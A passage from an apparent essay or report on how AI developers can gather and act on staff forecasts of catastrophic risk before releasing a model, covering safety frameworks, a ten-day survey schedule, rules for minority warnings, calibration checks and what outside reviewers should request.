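One forecast at Google did change a decision. The first market gave a very low probability that the company would hire a certain senior executive on time, a goal it had set for six quarters in a row. Managers then "made some hard decisions" and completed the hire by the deadline. The forecast concerned a goal that the executives already had and could still meet. The case also shows the settlement problem in a real company, because anyone who still held a bet against the hire presumably lost points when the warning led managers to complete it.

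Cowgill advised Schwarz to treat each decision-maker as a client and find out what they needed. For a release, that means asking the committee before the survey which answer would make it delay. If no answer would, running the survey is pointless. Schwarz also mentions that managers like being able to deny that they foresaw a failure. A written forecast of 12% would make that impossible, which is probably another reason for a committee to avoid asking for one.

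### Who decides under current frameworks

Published safety frameworks are fairly clear about who decides. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections. The company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how it meets new California and European Union laws, it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

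An earlier version of Anthropic's policy left the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and provided for feedback from experts inside and outside the company. In April 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders a larger role by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, request outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has separate sections on how to select these reviewers and what access they get.

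Anthropic's staff can also see more of the argument than the public can. The public version of the company's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, omits some passages. The company showed them to an internal Stress-Testing Team and to technical employees more broadly, and planned to ask reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. An employee who reads the full text can notice that a fact is missing. But by then the company has written its conclusion, and objecting to a finished report takes more courage than answering a question.

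These arrangements don't ensure that a minority view reaches the developer's leaders. If an advisory group of ten sends them only one recommendation, they may never learn that two members opposed it, or that one of the two had read the incident log. The group should send each member's probabilities and reasons along with its recommendation. If the leaders reject the recommendation, they should write down why.

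Abaluck would take part of the decision away from the company, because he thinks developers have too little incentive to reduce risks that fall on everyone else. In his proposal, an outside agency would run AI models that have read-only access to a developer's code, training runs and research notes and use it to forecast specific disasters. A high forecast would trigger regulatory oversight, most naturally a pause. The pause would end once the forecast risk from resuming work had stayed lower for a fixed period. He accepts that the best human forecasters still beat the models, and he wants the models validated before they are used. The proposal also has the void-bet problem, since a forecast that stops a release can't be scored. Abaluck would therefore test the forecasters on other events that happen more often.

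### A two-week schedule

The methods in the earlier sections fit into ten working days if they run alongside the final tests.

| Day | What happens | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The committee lists its options, the cost of an incident and the risk at which it would delay | Committee chair |
| 1–2 | The organiser lists the sources of evidence, drafts the questions and tries them on three people | Organiser |
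| 3–4 | Staff answer alone, with probabilities, sources and first-hand facts | Organiser |
| 5 | The organiser groups the answers by source, sends out the list of facts and opens contracts on tests due by day 8 | Organiser |
| 5–8 | Investigators check every warning that meets the trigger, while staff look for dangerous combinations | Lead investigator |
| 8 | Tests settle the contracts, and staff give their second answers | Organiser |
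| 9 | The panel gives its own probability, and the organiser writes a two-page summary | Panel chair, organiser |
| 10 | Committee members write down their probabilities, then meet, and the decision-maker signs a written decision | Decision-maker |

The organiser is responsible for the whole schedule and shouldn't receive a launch bonus. Abaluck's template for questions specifies the event, date, severity, condition (such as release by a certain date without a certain safeguard), population and the model's role in causing the harm. The model's role is easy to leave out of a draft question, and people will then argue about whether an attacker who used the model would have succeeded without it.

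Fixed rules should determine when an investigation starts, so that nobody has to decide whether a colleague deserves to be taken seriously. In the example, an investigation starts if anyone with first-hand evidence estimates the risk at 7.5% or more, even if the pooled estimate is 3%. It also starts if someone reports behaviour that nobody can explain, or if nobody has given an answer about one of the sources on the list.

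Many of these alarms will be false. If each of 40 employees independently has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, there is an 87% chance of at least one false alarm per release. The trigger should therefore start an investigation that takes a day or two, and only the result of that investigation should delay the launch.

Minority warnings need their own rule, because averaging would hide them. A warning based on first-hand evidence stays open until someone outside the product team has checked the evidence and written down what they found. The person who raised the warning sees the findings and can add a paragraph, which goes to the decision-maker unedited. If the warning was anonymous, a third party can carry the messages. If the warning is still open on day 10, the decision-maker must delay the release or sign a statement explaining why the company is going ahead. Before the GPT-4o launch,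 such a rule could have made someone investigate the testers' unease instead of weighing it against the A/B results.

Committee members have information but also want a particular outcome, so they write down their probabilities before they discuss the decision. Monroe and Waggoner (2024), in *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions*, studied groups like this and proposed a method in which members forecast first and then vote. The method gives every option some chance of winning, so a developer can't adopt all of it, but it can still collect forecasts before the decision. A member who has already written down 12% will find it harder to argue later that there is no risk.

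The written decision should contain the pooled estimate and the range of answers, the delay calculation, every warning and how it was closed, and the events that would make the company withdraw the model.

### Checking whether the method works

A developer can't judge the method by counting disasters. With 12 releases a year and a 2% risk each, it can expect

4 × 12 × 0.02 = 0.96

incidents in four years, and there is a 38% chance that it will see none. By the time the record was long enough to show an error in the forecasts, the models, the staff and the questions would all have changed.

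The developer has to check staff's calibration on questions that resolve often. Abaluck suggests asking about release dates, unreleased models' benchmark results and security incidents short of a disaster. A developer that asks 20 such questions per release and makes 12 releases a year will have 240 results after a year. Suppose staff gave each of 50 unrelated events a 30% chance. If they were well calibrated, about 15 should happen, and 25 would be unlikely by chance. The developer should also put the same questions to outsiders who have only public information. If the insiders do no better, the method isn't bringing out what they know.

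Comparing staff forecasts of benchmark results with the actual results shows whether people answer carefully and whether the organisers combine the answers sensibly. If the forecasts are poor, the developer has little reason to trust its estimates of rarer events, though good forecasts don't prove that staff can judge a 1% risk of catastrophe.

The company can plant facts to test whether what staff know reaches the day 9 summary. Someone outside the process puts a known flaw in a test environment where only one team is likely to find it, then checks whether the summary includes it. They can also give each of two teams half of a problem to test whether the company puts the halves together. If six of ten planted facts reach the summary, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, because ten is a small sample. Staff should know that facts are sometimes planted, and the person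 who planted them must remove them from the file before the committee decides. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview describes a similar approach, testing the company's training monitoring on known cases.

After an incident, reviewers should find out why it wasn't prevented, since each reason has a different remedy. Perhaps nobody knew about the risk, or someone knew but wasn't asked about it in the survey, or someone reported it but only the average answer was passed on, or the committee read the warning and approved the release anyway. The reviewers should work from the original answers, since people's memories change once they know how things turned out.

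They should also review some releases that went well, to check whether warnings come more often, or with better evidence, before the releases that go wrong. If 87% of releases have at least one false alarm, 87% of incidents will seem to have had a warning even if the warnings are worthless. The review should include cancelled releases too, because the company can keep testing the model and find out whether the reported flaw was real. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports are to include reviews of past decisions, so the company could publish such findings there.

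### What an outside reviewer should ask to see

An outsider can't check a pooled probability by looking at it. METR was able to criticise Anthropic's survey on Claude Opus 4.6 in detail because it had the questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. A reviewer should ask for:

- **The rules set in advance.** These are the questions, the assumed cost of an incident and the risk at which the committee would delay, with proof that they existed before the answers came in. The company can lodge a dated copy with a third party.
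- **The list of evidence.** It should show how many people had seen each source first-hand, how many the organisers asked and how many answered. A source with no answers matters more than a low response rate overall.
- **First and second answers.** The reviewer needs both sets with names removed, and a record of everyone the organisers contacted in between, to check that the follow-ups weren't one-sided.
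- **The calculation.** The reviewer should be able to repeat it and see how far the result moves under other assumptions about shared evidence.
- **The trading records.** They should show who traded, who had a stake in the launch and whether the price moved just before the committee looked at it.
- **Every warning and its answer.** This includes dissent within the advisory group and the names of its members. OpenAI's framework did not identify the members of its Safety Advisory Group in April 2025, as *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* pointed out, and without names nobody can check for conflicts of interest.
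- **The method's record.** The reviewer needs the results of the frequent questions, the planted facts and the incident reviews, along with every case in which staff answers changed a decision. If they changed nothing in 30 releases, the company may have been lucky with its models, but it is more likely that the committee wasn't listening.

A company could prepare all these documents carefully and still leave out the most important answer. The reviewer should therefore choose a few respondents at random, including some whose teams reported no concerns, and ask each privately whether the summary includes what they told the company.
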